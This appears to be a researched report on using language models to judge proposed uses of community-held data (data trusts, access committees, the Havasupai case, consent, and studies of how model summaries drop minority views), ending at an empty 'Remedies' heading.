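# Using language models to judge proposed data uses against a community's stated values

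## The task and the ways a judgement can be faithful

Many communities hold data about their members. Patients pool medical records, tribes keep health and genetic data, and towns link school records to housing records. Researchers, companies and public agencies ask to use the data. Each request, or data-use proposal, names a purpose and a party and states conditions, and somebody has to accept or reject it. The community has usually written down some of its wishes in community documents, such as a charter, a policy, consent forms or the minutes of earlier decisions. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can use those documents and members' opinions to produce a verdict on a new proposal. How good the verdict is depends on what it should match, and there is more than one possible standard.

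Two forms of organisation come up often. In a data cooperative, members own the organisation and vote on its rules. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces the idea to Hardjono and Pentland, who in 2019 modelled it on the credit union. Their cooperative gathers members' personal data, analyses it on their behalf and returns the value to them. In a data trust, a board of trustees manages data for other people, much as trustees manage money or land. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes such a trust for the text and images that AI companies train on.

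### Who decides today

For much health data, the individual decides first by signing a consent form. These forms are a poor guide for judging later uses. The MRCT Center's *QUALITY AND TRANSPARENCY* listing for a May 2026 review in the journal NEJM AI describes them as lengthy and above most participants' reading level. People also sign only once, often before anyone has thought of the use being proposed. The GovLab's *Reimagining Data Governance for AI*, written with the French development agency, proposes "social licensing" instead of one-time consent. A social licence is a community's continuing acceptance of a data use, beyond what the law and individual forms require.

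After the form is signed, a data access committee often decides whether to grant a researcher's request for controlled data. Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2024) surveyed 35 members of such committees around the world for *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*. Of those who described how their committee reaches a final decision, 41% said it must be unanimous, 41% said it takes a majority vote, and 15% said the chair decides. According to *Best Practices*, guidance from EGA, a European archive of genetic data, no procedural standard applies across committees, so reviews can be inconsistent.

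Some data trusts let a committee block a proposed use. *Infrastructure and operating processes of PIONEER*, the protocol for a British hub of acute-care data, provides for a committee whose refusal is binding. Its members try to reach a unanimous decision through discussion. If they can't, approval needs the support of 80% of them.

The Charlotte Regional Data Trust, a nonprofit in North Carolina, holds linked records on housing, schooling, policing and social services. Idzikowski's *Participatory data governance* explains that the trust examines whether a use is legal, whether it is ethical and whether it is a good idea. Lawyers deal with legality. An oversight committee of faculty members and representatives of the agencies that supply the data reviews every request, weighing risks against public benefit. A separate community committee includes people whose records are in the data, and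 the trust draws on both committees to decide whether a use is a good idea. *How is the Data Trust used in 2026?* (Idzikowski, 2026) lists five approved projects. One uses five datasets, including homelessness records, to compare the schooling and service use of immigrants' children with those of children of US-born parents. Such a study may well help the families it describes, but they may also have reasons to worry about who sees their records.

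### Why people look to models

Committees mostly lack time. In the survey by Lawson and colleagues, 57% of members said their committee received fewer than ten requests a month, but 71% said committee service was not part of their job description, so they fit the reviews around other work. About a quarter of the committees took a month or more over a request. Half of the members had seen requests increase over time, and almost none had seen them fall. The most common cause of delay was an incomplete form (71%), though 29% also cited disagreement within the committee about what the terms of use allowed. These are small numbers from genomic repositories, and a patient cooperative or a tribe may see a handful of requests a year. It may also have fewer people to read them. Even an established repository can fall behind when staff leave. PhysioNet's *Delays in reviewing applications for credentialed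 access* (2026) announced significant delays in June after staffing changes.

Long request forms add to committees' workload. *A qualitative interview study to determine barriers and facilitators* (Rahimzadeh, Baek and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 committee members and found forms that ran from 3 to 18 pages. One interviewee complained about how long all nine members of the committee, who were institutional directors or professors, took to read a request, and thought software that did half the work would win them over. Yet every interviewee rejected full automation. One doubted that software could replace the community members on the committee, because they raise concerns that a scientific reviewer would miss. The interviews took place in mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released, and concerned rule-based tools. Language models handle free text far better than those tools did,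 which weakens the objection that requests "don't neatly fit into check boxes" but not the objection about who should take part in the review.

### What goes in and what comes out

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It answers a question by generating text piece by piece. According to *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022), developers usually train a model in two stages, first on as large and varied a collection of text as they can, and then on narrower material for a specific job. The second stage, called fine-tuning, changes the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output. A community could fine-tune a model on its own charter, minutes and past decisions.

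A cheaper method leaves the model's weights unchanged and puts the material in the prompt, which is all the text the model receives when asked for an answer. *Data Product MCP* (2026) describes a company system whose prompt contains fixed instructions for a structured review, along with the contracts and policies that apply to the data. Given the stated purpose of a request, the model produces warnings about possible violations, and the person responsible for the data then approves or rejects the request.

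If the documents are too long for the prompt, or so long that the model misses the relevant clause, a search step can select the passages that bear on the proposal and put only those in the prompt, a method called retrieval. A committee can then inspect exactly which passages the model was given, which is not possible after fine-tuning.

The input is the community's documents, its members' opinions and the proposal. The documents and opinions contain the community's stated values, meaning whatever it has said it wants or refuses. The output is a verdict with reasons. The obvious verdicts are "approve", "refuse" and "approve on conditions", but a useful system also needs a way to report that the input does not settle the matter.

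### An asthma cooperative and its three proposals

In an invented example, a cooperative of 1,000 asthma patients in one town holds its members' medical records and inhaler readings. Its charter favours "research that benefits our town" and forbids the sale of data. The cooperative receives three proposals to use the data.

- A university wants to compare asthma attacks with air pollution, street by street, and will publish the results.
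- An insurer offers a fee for the records, which it would use to build a model for setting premiums.
- A drug firm wants to train a diagnostic model on the records. It offers no money, but the town's clinic would get a free licence to use the finished product.

The charter permits the pollution study and rules out the insurer's purchase. The drug firm's offer is harder to judge. Training a commercial product may or may not count as "research". The clinic's patients would benefit, but so would the firm, probably by much more. A free licence in return for data could be a sale by barter, or it could be the sort of local benefit the founders hoped for. The documents neither permit nor prohibit the use, and a lawyer or a language model could argue either side.

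### Three targets

A judgement is faithful to the text if it follows from the documents, including what they leave open. Careful readers can check this. A judgement is faithful to members' views if it matches what members now say about the proposal when asked, which a survey can check. It is faithful to members' considered decisions if it matches what they would decide after learning the details and discussing them. The only direct way to check this is to hold the discussion, at least with a fair sample of members.

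A judgement can be faithful to a charter but not to the community's views, partly because a few people write a charter that many live under. Civic Data Cooperative's *charter how to guide* (2025) presents 11 principles for the use of data and AI in the Liverpool City Region, drawn from the views of 59 residents. A model could apply all 11 perfectly and still misjudge what the rest of the region thinks of a particular project. People's views also change after a charter is written. Jernite and colleagues allowed for this in their list of values for governing language data, which includes under participation that the other values and their definitions can change with people's needs and feedback.

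Suppose the asthma cooperative sends its 1,000 members a one-line question about the drug firm, and 620 say no, many of them because they distrust drug companies. The cooperative then holds two evening meetings, where the firm and a doctor from the clinic answer questions. Members learn that the free licence would run out after three years. By the end, most would accept the proposal if the firm made the licence permanent. Each of the following verdicts is correct by only one standard.

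| Verdict on the drug firm's proposal | The text | Members' views | Considered decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The charter does not settle this" | Matches | Gives no answer | Gives no answer |
| "Refuse" | Misses: the charter contains no such ban | Matches | Misses |
| "Approve if the licence is permanent" | Misses: the charter contains no such permission | Misses | Matches |

The opposite could just as easily have happened at the meetings, with members favouring the firm at first and having doubts once they had read the contract. A model could not have used the charter or the survey to predict which would happen.

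When a developer claims that a model "reflects the community's values", it matters which target they have in mind. The text is the best target where it is clear, since members agreed to it and can amend it. If the insurer promised every member a discount, a majority might come to like the sale, but the right verdict would still be "refuse" until they changed the charter. Where the text doesn't address the question, a survey is quick and records what real people said, but many respondents will not have thought about the question before. Considered decisions seem the best guide in such cases, and existing committees already work on something like this principle. Idzikowski writes that good decisions about data "cannot be made in a hurry". Considered decisions are also the hardest to find out, and they depend on who attends the meetings and who supplies the information.

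### Whether anyone has tested the whole task

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of the whole task. Such a test would give a model a real community's documents and its members' opinions, have it judge a set of proposals, and compare its verdicts with the members' own decisions. Existing systems do related jobs. *EthicAlly* (2025), for instance, describes a prototype assistant for research ethics in the social sciences and humanities. The prototype had undergone only small-scale trials, and its developer wanted far more testing before making confident claims about its accuracy.

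The nearest thing to a test comes from company data. Al Mandalawi, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Aware Generative AI for Safe, Auditable Data Access Governance*, gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the written policies of invented organisations in finance, healthcare and technology. For each request, the model had to return "approve", "deny" or "conditional", with reasons. The fourteen test cases had known right answers, with four approvals, five denials and five conditional approvals. The model got ten right, and its four errors were all too permissive. It gave conditional approval to three of the five requests it should have denied, and it approved outright one request that needed conditions.

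The researchers then applied hard rules that force a denial when, for example, a request has no stated purpose or an outside party has no sharing agreement. The rules corrected the three softened denials and raised the score to thirteen. With so few cases, the results are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is 45% to 88% for the model alone and 69% to 99% with the rules. Newer models might do better without the rules, but nobody seems to have rerun the cases.

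The false approval rate depends on whether softened denials count as approvals. Al Mandalawi and colleagues count all three and report a rate of three in five, although their formula counts only outright approvals and would give zero. For a community, softened denials should count. A wrongful approval, in which the model accepts a use that the community would refuse, does harm even with conditions attached, because the data is still shared. The expert scoring, however, rated all fourteen of the model's original decisions appropriate, including the three softened denials.

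The experiment included no community or members' opinions, so it is evidence only about faithfulness to the text, and mostly to clear text. A hard rule against sale would stop the asthma cooperative's insurer in the same way. It would not stop the drug firm unless someone had already decided that a free licence counts as payment. After applying the hard rules, the published procedure conditionally approves an uncertain case if safeguards are available, and otherwise denies it and refers it upwards. Removing names from the records would probably count as a safeguard, in which case the system would conditionally release the members' data to the drug firm before anyone had asked the members.

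## Collecting a community's documents and opinions

Before a model can judge the drug firm's offer, the asthma cooperative has to collect what it and its members have already said: its charter, 1,000 signed consent forms, its committee's minutes and the answers to a one-line survey. Different people wrote these at different times, and no source includes everyone's views.

### What each kind of source can show

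A charter sets out a community's principles. Founders usually write it, perhaps with a lawyer, so people who joined later had no say in the wording. Neither did people who appear in the data without being members, such as relatives in a patient's family history. A charter stays in force until members amend it, but its wording can become outdated, as "research" may have in the asthma cooperative's charter. Dated copies of earlier versions help because they show what members thought worth changing.

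Consent forms record what members permitted, but they are weak evidence of what members value, because the researcher or institution writes the form and the member only signs it. People who refused to sign leave no form and usually no reasons. The wording of forms also changes over time. One member may have agreed to "asthma research" and another, nine years later, to "health research, including by companies". The cooperative then can't give the drug firm one answer that covers every member, and it needs to know which version each member signed.

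Minutes and past decisions show how a community applied its principles. If the committee once turned down an inhaler manufacturer and the minutes give the reason, that reason is a better guide to the drug firm's offer than anything in the charter. But minutes may reduce an hour's argument to two lines, and they leave out requests that staff discouraged early on. Decisions also go out of date. A refusal over poor security matters less once the applicant has fixed the problem.

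Surveys and interviews give individuals' views, but the organisers choose the questions and the results leave out people who don't reply. Answers go out of date quickly, since one news story about a data leak can change them, and people may choose differently from what they say they would accept. Interviews reach fewer people than surveys but bring out people's reasons and the conditions under which they would accept a use. Some collections are fairly large. *Meet Boston, Unscripted* (Rakhilin, 2025) describes a public website with over 250 recorded conversations from 11 Boston communities.

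Research on the wider public can suggest what to ask. HDRN Canada's *Social licence for health data uses* reports a repeated finding that many people support using health data for public benefit, but only if someone addresses their concerns about privacy, commercial motives and fairness. A one-line survey about the drug firm would miss those conditions.

### Who speaks at meetings

Meetings can produce a lot of text from only a few people. Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, transcribed more than 25,000 city council meetings in 115 California cities between 2015 and 2024. They matched speakers' names to voter records from 2018 onwards. About one registered voter in 1,000 spoke in a given year, and most speakers did so at more than one meeting.

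| | Speakers | Other registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 53 | 48 |
| Women | 48% | 53% |
| White, non-Hispanic | 62% | 46% |
| Homeowners | 74% | 70% |

The matching worked for about 70% of names and least well for names of African origin, so the true racial gap may be slightly smaller. The comparison also leaves out residents who aren't registered to vote. More people came when the agenda featured land use and zoning, which suggests that a town's transcripts will contain plenty about building and little about data. Making it easier to comment may not make the speakers more representative. When cities stopped taking live comments by video or telephone after the pandemic, fewer people spoke, but the mix of speakers did not clearly change.

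Of the council votes that Martin and Venugopal identified, 87% were unanimous and only about 1% failed. If a data committee's record looks similar, a model that always answered "approve" would match nearly every past decision, and the record would contain hardly any refusals to learn from. Data committees may well refuse more often than councils, but comparable figures for their minutes, or for consent forms and member surveys, do not seem to exist.

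Automatic transcription adds its own errors. Martin and Venugopal used a language model to identify speakers, and it agreed with human labellers 87% of the time on whether a speaker was an official or a member of the public. Where both the model and the labellers gave a name, the surnames matched exactly in 74% of cases, and most mismatches came from attaching a name to the wrong stretch of speech. A cooperative that processed its meetings this way could attribute the drug firm's sales pitch to one of its members.

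Public comments are easier to check when each one is linked to its recording. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes VoicesView, a search tool for council meetings in Ann Arbor and Seattle. A user types in an issue, the tool finds ten comments on it, and a language model summarises them, citing each one. Selecting a citation opens the full comment and the video at the moment the person spoke. Readers can check who spoke and what they said, but not whether the ten comments were a fair selection. Summaries can also leave out views.

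### The Havasupai blood samples

Even a document that everyone signed can misrepresent what they agreed to. The Havasupai, a tribe in the Grand Canyon, had a serious problem with diabetes. In 1989 members approached John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, who enlisted Therese Markow, a geneticist there. According to *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* (American Indian and Alaska Native), about 400 members gave blood between 1990 and 1994. They believed the research was about diabetes, but the form they all signed allowed the researchers to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders".

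Accounts of the case differ. *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty* counts about 100 people in 1990 and 130 more by 1994. It quotes the same form but says the researchers did not obtain written informed consent, because they told members only about diabetes.

The researchers found no genetic link to diabetes, but work on the samples continued without the tribe's knowledge, with studies of schizophrenia, alcoholism, inbreeding and the tribe's migration. The migration research was offensive because the Havasupai hold that their ancestors were created in the canyon. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor, recalls in *The Ethics of Our Inquiry* that the research used their DNA to support an origin in Asia. Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, learned of the other studies at a dissertation presentation in 2003.

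The tribe sued the following year. *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans* adds that the university's ethics board had approved research on schizophrenia as well as diabetes. Members said nobody had made this clear to them, and that they would have refused because mental illness carried a heavy stigma. The parties settled in April 2010, and the tribe received money and got the samples back. The settlement left open whether the form's wording covered the later studies.

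A model given only the consent form would probably have approved the schizophrenia study, since the form covered behavioural and medical disorders. It would have had good grounds to reject the migration study, which didn't concern a disorder. If the prompt had also included the tribal council's decision of May 1990, which authorised research into a genetic link with diabetes, the model could at least have reported a conflict between the decision and the form. A community should therefore store each consent form with whatever people heard or read when they signed it, such as leaflets and recruiters' scripts, and with the decision that let the researchers in.

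Removing people's names would not have solved the problem. A study can still stigmatise a whole group if the samples carry the group's name. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* explains that US federal rules on human subjects do not cover research on samples that nobody can link to identifiable people.

### Six questions for the drug firm

The consent form in the Havasupai case was deliberately broad and listed no forbidden uses. The GovLab has designed a method for asking a community about such limits before anyone reuses its data. Organisers establish what people want, write it into an agreement and enforce that agreement. They begin by deciding who counts as the community, who can legitimately speak for it and how much power participants will have, from only receiving information to sharing in the decision.

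Trained facilitators then guide workshops or focus groups through a questionnaire with six headings. The table shows the questionnaire applied to the drug firm's proposal, using the cooperative's charter and the firm's original offer.

| Heading | What the questionnaire covers | What the charter and offer contain | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | Purpose, fit with local priorities, forbidden uses | The charter favours "research that benefits our town" and forbids sale | Whether a commercial product counts as research, and whether a free licence counts as payment |
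| What | Types of data, sensitive items, level of detail | The firm wants medical records | Whether it needs whole records or only the entries on asthma, and whether names come off |
| Who | Custodians, access, products that third parties derive from the data | The firm would train the model and the clinic would use it | Whether contractors may see the records, and whether the firm may sell the model elsewhere |
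| How | Security, audits, complaints, ownership | Nothing | Whether the records leave the cooperative's computers, and who checks what the firm does |
| When | Duration, deletion, review, withdrawal | Nothing | How long the firm keeps the records, and how long the clinic's licence lasts |
| Where | Storage, transfer abroad, applicable law | The charter says who should benefit, not where data may go | Which country would hold the records, and whose courts would hear a dispute |

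The charter helps answer "why" but hardly helps with the rest. Some of the gaps are questions of fact for the firm, such as where its servers are. A model could draft those questions and send them to the firm before the committee meets. The cooperative would then have learned about the three-year licence much sooner. Other gaps are choices for the members, such as whether they regard a free licence as a sale. The firm's disclosures can't settle that, and a model that filled in the answer would be inventing a value for the members.

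The GovLab's toolkit also has sample contract clauses, one of which limits use of the data to the agreed purpose and requires explicit, documented approval for anything else, including commercial sale and AI training. Under such a clause, a use the agreement doesn't mention is prohibited until it is approved. That would protect the asthma patients from an over-permissive model, but the members would have more requests to consider.

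A community's answers sometimes surprise outsiders. In a British trial that the GovLab describes, 15 community choirs negotiated terms for using their recordings to train AI, and singers strongly preferred credit for the choir over individual credit. A form with questions only about privacy and payment would not have revealed this preference.

A completed questionnaire can also give a false impression of agreement. Under the GovLab's later guide, as described by IDSD (a network for digital self-determination), facilitators record disagreement, uncertainty and non-negotiable limits. Sometimes the reuse should stop. These notes are at least as useful to a model as the majority's answer, because they show where the model should not sound sure.

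*A Path to Social Licence* (2017), a set of guidelines from New Zealand, warns that organisations may need to do more than answer key questions to win acceptance when a use is novel or the community has little trust. Both are true of the drug firm's offer.

The GovLab says social licensing remains largely experimental. It has no finished tools for enforcing or renewing an agreement, and one problem it lists as unsolved is how a community could withdraw rights over data it has already shared. Repeated consultation also wears people out, especially if they see no benefit. The cooperative could keep a dated record of members' standing answers on matters such as storage and names, and hold meetings only about questions in a new proposal that those answers don't cover.

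### Permission to use the documents

The Havasupai gave their blood for one purpose and researchers used it for others. A community can also use its members' words for purposes they didn't agree to. Suppose a mother tells a cooperative meeting that her son's asthma got worse after the family moved into a damp flat. She is talking to her neighbours and hasn't agreed to let a model search her remark whenever a company asks for data.

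A Boston project to build a chatbot called "On the Porch" leaves such decisions largely to a neighbourhood. Boston University says the chatbot was built with the Talbot Norfolk Triangle community in Dorchester, using calls to the city's 311 and 911 lines, policy documents and hours of meetings and conversations. New America's *Making AI Work for the Public* (2025), a report by members of the project, says local leaders felt they depended too heavily on the city for data about themselves and wanted a resource of their own. *On The Porch*, an account by one of the student builders, says a civic association representing 26 blocks guided the work and held meetings that supplied some of the data.

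Nigel Jacob of RethinkAI, the group behind the project, states in MIT's *Building Together* the principle that the community decides what goes into the collection. He also imagines the mayor or a developer consulting such a model before the first public meeting about a new building, to get an early sense of local attitudes. That might make the meeting better informed. It would also use remarks from earlier meetings to inform people the speakers may not have expected to reach, and Boston University's short description does not mention whether the speakers gave permission.

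BU Spark's *Community Sentiment Analysis Platform*, the project's code page, shows that the chatbot retrieves passages from meeting transcripts and policy documents, although Boston University and New America both describe the model as "trained" on this material. If someone wants a remark removed, staff can delete the passage from a database far more easily than from a model's weights. The software requires a key for Google's Gemini models, so the passages retrieved for each question presumably go to Google.

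Soon after the release of GPT-4, South, Zyskind and colleagues at MIT proposed a design that gives more control to the individual. *Secure Community Transformers* describes a shared pool of members' data that a language model can search.

1. A member encrypts a record before uploading it. Only a sealed area of the server's processor, called a trusted execution environment, holds the key that can decrypt it. Even the server's administrator cannot look inside.
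2. A program, which may itself be a language model, rewrites the record without identifying details.
3. The member can inspect the rewritten version and delete it if it still gives too much away.
4. The model answers questions by retrieval from the rewritten records.

Members can withdraw at any time, which removes both the original and the rewritten version of what they contributed. The community can appoint a board to control access to the raw data, and the system can require a majority of the board to approve before it opens any of that data. The community can also shut the system down and delete all the pooled data.

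The design is meant for answering members' questions, for example about local doctors, but it would work just as well for collecting opinions on data use. Its weakest point is the rewriting, which South and colleagues tried only informally with GPT-4. They warn that someone who knows the community may recognise a person from the details that remain. In a cooperative of 1,000 people in one town, "a mother in a damp flat whose son has asthma" might be enough to identify her. Sealed processors are also vulnerable to some known attacks.

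The best models ran only on companies' own servers, so using one meant sending text outside the community. South and colleagues suggest having a smaller local model remove identifying details first. Communities can also run the whole system themselves. Brookline Interactive Group, a community media station in Massachusetts, offers other stations an open-source set-up that keeps the data in local storage.

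The asthma cooperative could borrow from both projects by having members vote on which kinds of material to collect and letting each speaker check their own remarks. When it asks for permission, it would need to name the actual use, with a question such as "May we use your comments to help a computer model judge requests from outside organisations?" It would also have to decide what to do if the mother withdraws her remark after the model has cited it in a verdict. Deleting every trace would leave the committee unable to explain its decision, but keeping a copy would break the promise that she could withdraw. The cooperative should tell her before she speaks which it will do.

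## Summarising the material without losing minority views

After its two evening meetings, the asthma cooperative invites written comments on the drug firm's proposal, and 100 members reply. The committee could read 100 comments in an afternoon, but it would struggle with several years of comments, minutes and survey answers, so somebody will want to reduce them to a page of principles. Committee members may then read the page instead of the comments, and a model judging the next proposal may receive only the page in its prompt, in which case a view missing from the page can't affect the verdict.

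Language models are an obvious tool for writing the page. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) proposes using them to summarise thousands of contributions to public debates, which trained facilitators would otherwise have to read and sort. It also warns that such summaries often underrepresent minority views.

### Four errors

A summary can contain a claim that no comment supports (invention) or leave out a view that people expressed (omission). It can turn "some members support some research" into "members support research" (overgeneralisation). It can also state an objection less strongly than the person who raised it did (softening).

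| Error | What members wrote | What the summary contains |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Nothing about the price of inhalers | "Members hope the deal will make inhalers cheaper" |
| Omission | Twelve objections to the firm's profit | Nothing about profit |
| Overgeneralisation | "I'd accept this if the licence were permanent" | "Members support commercial research" |
| Softening | "No company should make money from my son's illness" | "Some members have questions about the firm's role" |

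Comparing each sentence of a summary with the comments will reveal inventions, and usually overgeneralisations and softened objections too. Omissions are harder to find because there is no sentence to check. *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (Pi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes plain description, which it judges by fidelity to the source, from a set of themes, which it judges by coherence and coverage. A page of community principles is partly a description and partly a set of themes, so it needs a check for coverage as well as accuracy.

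### A coverage measure

Suppose a model writes this first draft from the 100 comments: "Most members would accept the proposal, many of them only if the clinic's free licence is permanent. Others accept it as offered because it would speed up diagnosis. Some want names removed from the records first."

Every sentence in the draft is true, but it doesn't mention the 12 members who objected to the firm's profit. Seven of them think no company should profit from members' illness. Three object because members would get no share of the money. The other two argue that a free licence in return for data is a sale, which the charter forbids.

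A simple coverage measure catches the omission. For each position, count the comments that the summary represents and divide by the number of comments in that position:

coverage of a position = comments represented ÷ comments in the position

A comment counts as represented only if a reader could learn both its verdict and its reason from the summary. A second draft might add the sentence "A few object because members would get no share of the profit", which would represent three of the 12 objections.

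| Position | Comments | Coverage, first draft | Coverage, second draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept if the licence is permanent | 48 | 100% | 100% |
| Accept as offered | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| Accept if names come off the records | 14 | 100% | 100% |
| Object to the firm's profit | 12 | 0% | 25% |
| Undecided | 6 | 0% | 0% |
| All comments | 100 | 82% | 85% |

Because the bottom row looks reasonable for both drafts, the committee needs a figure for each position. To cover the objections fully, the summary would have to include all three reasons. The reason with the fewest supporters may be the most important, because if those two members are right, the firm's offer would breach the charter. How much weight the 12 objections deserve is a separate question, but the committee can't consider it if the summary leaves them out.

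The measure depends on how the organisers sort the comments. If they group the 12 objections with the six undecided comments under "other concerns", a vague sentence about other concerns might seem to cover all 18. It helps to have two people sort the comments separately and compare results.

### Minority opinions in large tests

The largest test of the problem so far, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), also scores a summary against each opinion separately. To build its dataset, DeliberationBank, researchers asked ten questions on subjects such as tariffs and tipping, each to a different group of 300 Americans, and had five models write 750 summaries of the answers. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including how well it represented that opinion.

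The researchers used these ratings to train a small judge model, which scored the summaries of 18 language models on a scale from 0 to 1. They also collected 1,000 new opinions for two of the questions and asked each participant whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries represented the self-described minority less well than the other participants. The gap reached 0.08 on tariff policy and was about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. The larger gap slightly exceeds the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models. When the researchers compared randomly chosen groups, the gap was only 0.001 or 0.002, so the minority's small size doesn't explain the larger gaps.

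The judge model is a weak point because its scores correlated only moderately with people's ratings (about 0.48, against about 0.20 for the next best model). The same judge scored all 18 models, so a bias in it could produce the same pattern in each of them. The scores also don't measure how many minority opinions the summaries left out altogether.

The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content. Most models represented these less well too, with average gaps of 0.03 and 0.04 on the two questions. But the unusual opinions and the self-described minority overlapped by less than 10%. Some people felt alone in views that were fairly common, while others, such as a participant who welcomed tariffs for restarting conversations about race, didn't realise their reasons were rare. The cooperative therefore can't rely on members to point out their own minority views. For example,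 the two who called the licence a sale may well assume that everyone else noticed this too.

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model asked to guess members' objections without reading their comments would mostly produce the common ones. It compared 1,039 short essays that people wrote for 195 New York Times debates with essays by five leading models on the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, but only 3.4% of the models' were. When the prompt asked for as much variety as possible, the five models together recovered 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that one person had made. The models wrote essays rather than summaries, and they did not see the human arguments.

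### Broader claims and weaker objections

Science provides the best evidence on overgeneralisation. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes:

- A finding about a stated number of people becomes a claim about a whole category, as in "children like sweets".
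- A result in the past tense moves into the present.
- A description becomes a recommendation.

The odds of such a broad conclusion were twice as high in the models' summaries as in the original abstracts. For full medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with ones written by human experts, and the odds were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. The Claude models did best, and their summaries of abstracts did not differ significantly from the originals.

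Asking ChatGPT-4o for accuracy made its summaries of medical abstracts more likely to contain broad conclusions. Of 100 abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of the summaries written after a plain request and 80 of those written when the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower when the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, was 0 rather than 0.7.

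All ten models date from early 2025 or before, and scientific abstracts are tidier than members' comments, so the rates may differ for comments. But it is easy to see how the same three changes could occur. A summary could turn "In October, 48 of 100 comments accepted the proposal if the licence was permanent" into "members accept commercial research", and then into "the cooperative should accept commercial research". A committee could require every claim in a summary to have a number and a date, and could ban recommendations.

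Softening is harder to measure, and the evidence comes from models that write or edit rather than summarise. Kim and colleagues compared essays by people and models. On yes-or-no questions, people took a strong stance 76.1% of the time and models did so 63.4% of the time. The models also gave more general and more hedged reasons.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to a model, and about half of those relied on it heavily. Heavy use was associated with an increase of nearly 70% in essays that took no side. But participants chose how much to use the model, so people without a firm view may have used it more.

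The same researchers had three models edit 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written before ChatGPT existed. The models changed the essays much more than the students' own revisions did, and pushed them in a common direction. Even edits meant to correct only grammar altered the meaning. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", but Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison. The prompts included an expert's feedback on each essay, which may have encouraged larger changes.

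An organiser might ask a model to tidy up members' comments before anyone summarises them, perhaps to help people who write poorly. Huber and Niklaus (2025) found in *CLEAR* that models asked to improve argumentative texts shortened them, merged sentences and made them more persuasive overall. Such editing could make a hesitant comment sound confident or remove the detail that explained why a member was angry. The cooperative should keep the original comments and summarise from those. If they fit in the prompt, the model that judges the proposal could read them directly, since some evidence suggests that models learn more from raw discussion than from a summary profile.

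### Tests on government consultations

In early 2024 the Australian regulator ASIC tested Llama 2, a 2023 model, on summarising submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors rated its summaries well below those of ASIC's staff. The model is now long out of date, and newer government tests have had better results, though mostly on the narrower task of sorting responses by theme.

Consult, a tool from the British government's Incubator for AI, proposes a list of themes for each consultation question. Officials edit the list, and a language model then tags each response with the themes it mentions. For the Incubator's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a consultation on disability benefits. The evaluation uses the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of correct themes that the tool found with the share of its themes that were correct.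 Consult scored 0.816 against a single reviewer, while two reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, a government press release, reports similar results for a consultation on water, with scores of 0.79 and 0.82 for Consult and 0.74 between reviewers.

In the benefits consultation, the comparison probably makes Consult look better than it is. Reviewers saw Consult's tags before they made their own decisions, and they spent a median of 19 seconds on each response. The two scores also come from different phases of the review. In a smaller test on responses from a campaign website, the phase seemed to make a large difference. In the phase with two reviewers, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against them, slightly below their score of about 0.48 against each other. In the later phase with one reviewer,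 it scored about 0.86.

The reviewers added 19,047 tags and removed 6,498, so by their judgement Consult missed a theme almost three times as often as it added a wrong one. They marked 4.5% of responses, roughly 3,200, as making a point that was not on the list of themes. The Incubator for AI was reassured by this because it meant that no common theme was missing, but those responses are also the first place to look for uncommon views. The evaluation's check on the ranking of themes excluded any theme found in fewer than 5% of responses. The cooperative's 12 objections to profit would have passed that threshold as one theme, but the two-person argument about a sale would not have on its own.

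The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) includes a stricter test, in which the analysts and the tool identified themes independently. On 11 questions with about 9,100 responses, the tool found 124 of the analysts' 165 themes, or 75%, with a range of 57% to 85% by question. Another model was used to match the two sets of themes, and its matching was imperfect.

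When officials instead started from the tool's list and corrected it, the tool appeared to have found 90% of the final themes. According to the evaluation, reviewers may stay close to the answer they see first. Improvements to the tool and different questions may also explain some of the difference. Still, the test in which reviewers hadn't first seen the tool's answers seems a better guide to what it misses. A theme missed at this stage is also left out of the later counts, because the tool can't tag a response with a theme that isn't on the list.

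Both evaluations looked for bias against groups of people. The Incubator for AI found almost no difference in accuracy between people with and without a disability. The Department for Transport found no consistent pattern by age, ethnicity, education or several other characteristics, although its respondents came from an online research panel and included few older people. These results are encouraging, but checking for bias against groups can miss the loss of a minority view, because the people who hold it, such as the 12 members who object to profit, may have nothing else in common.

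### Remedies

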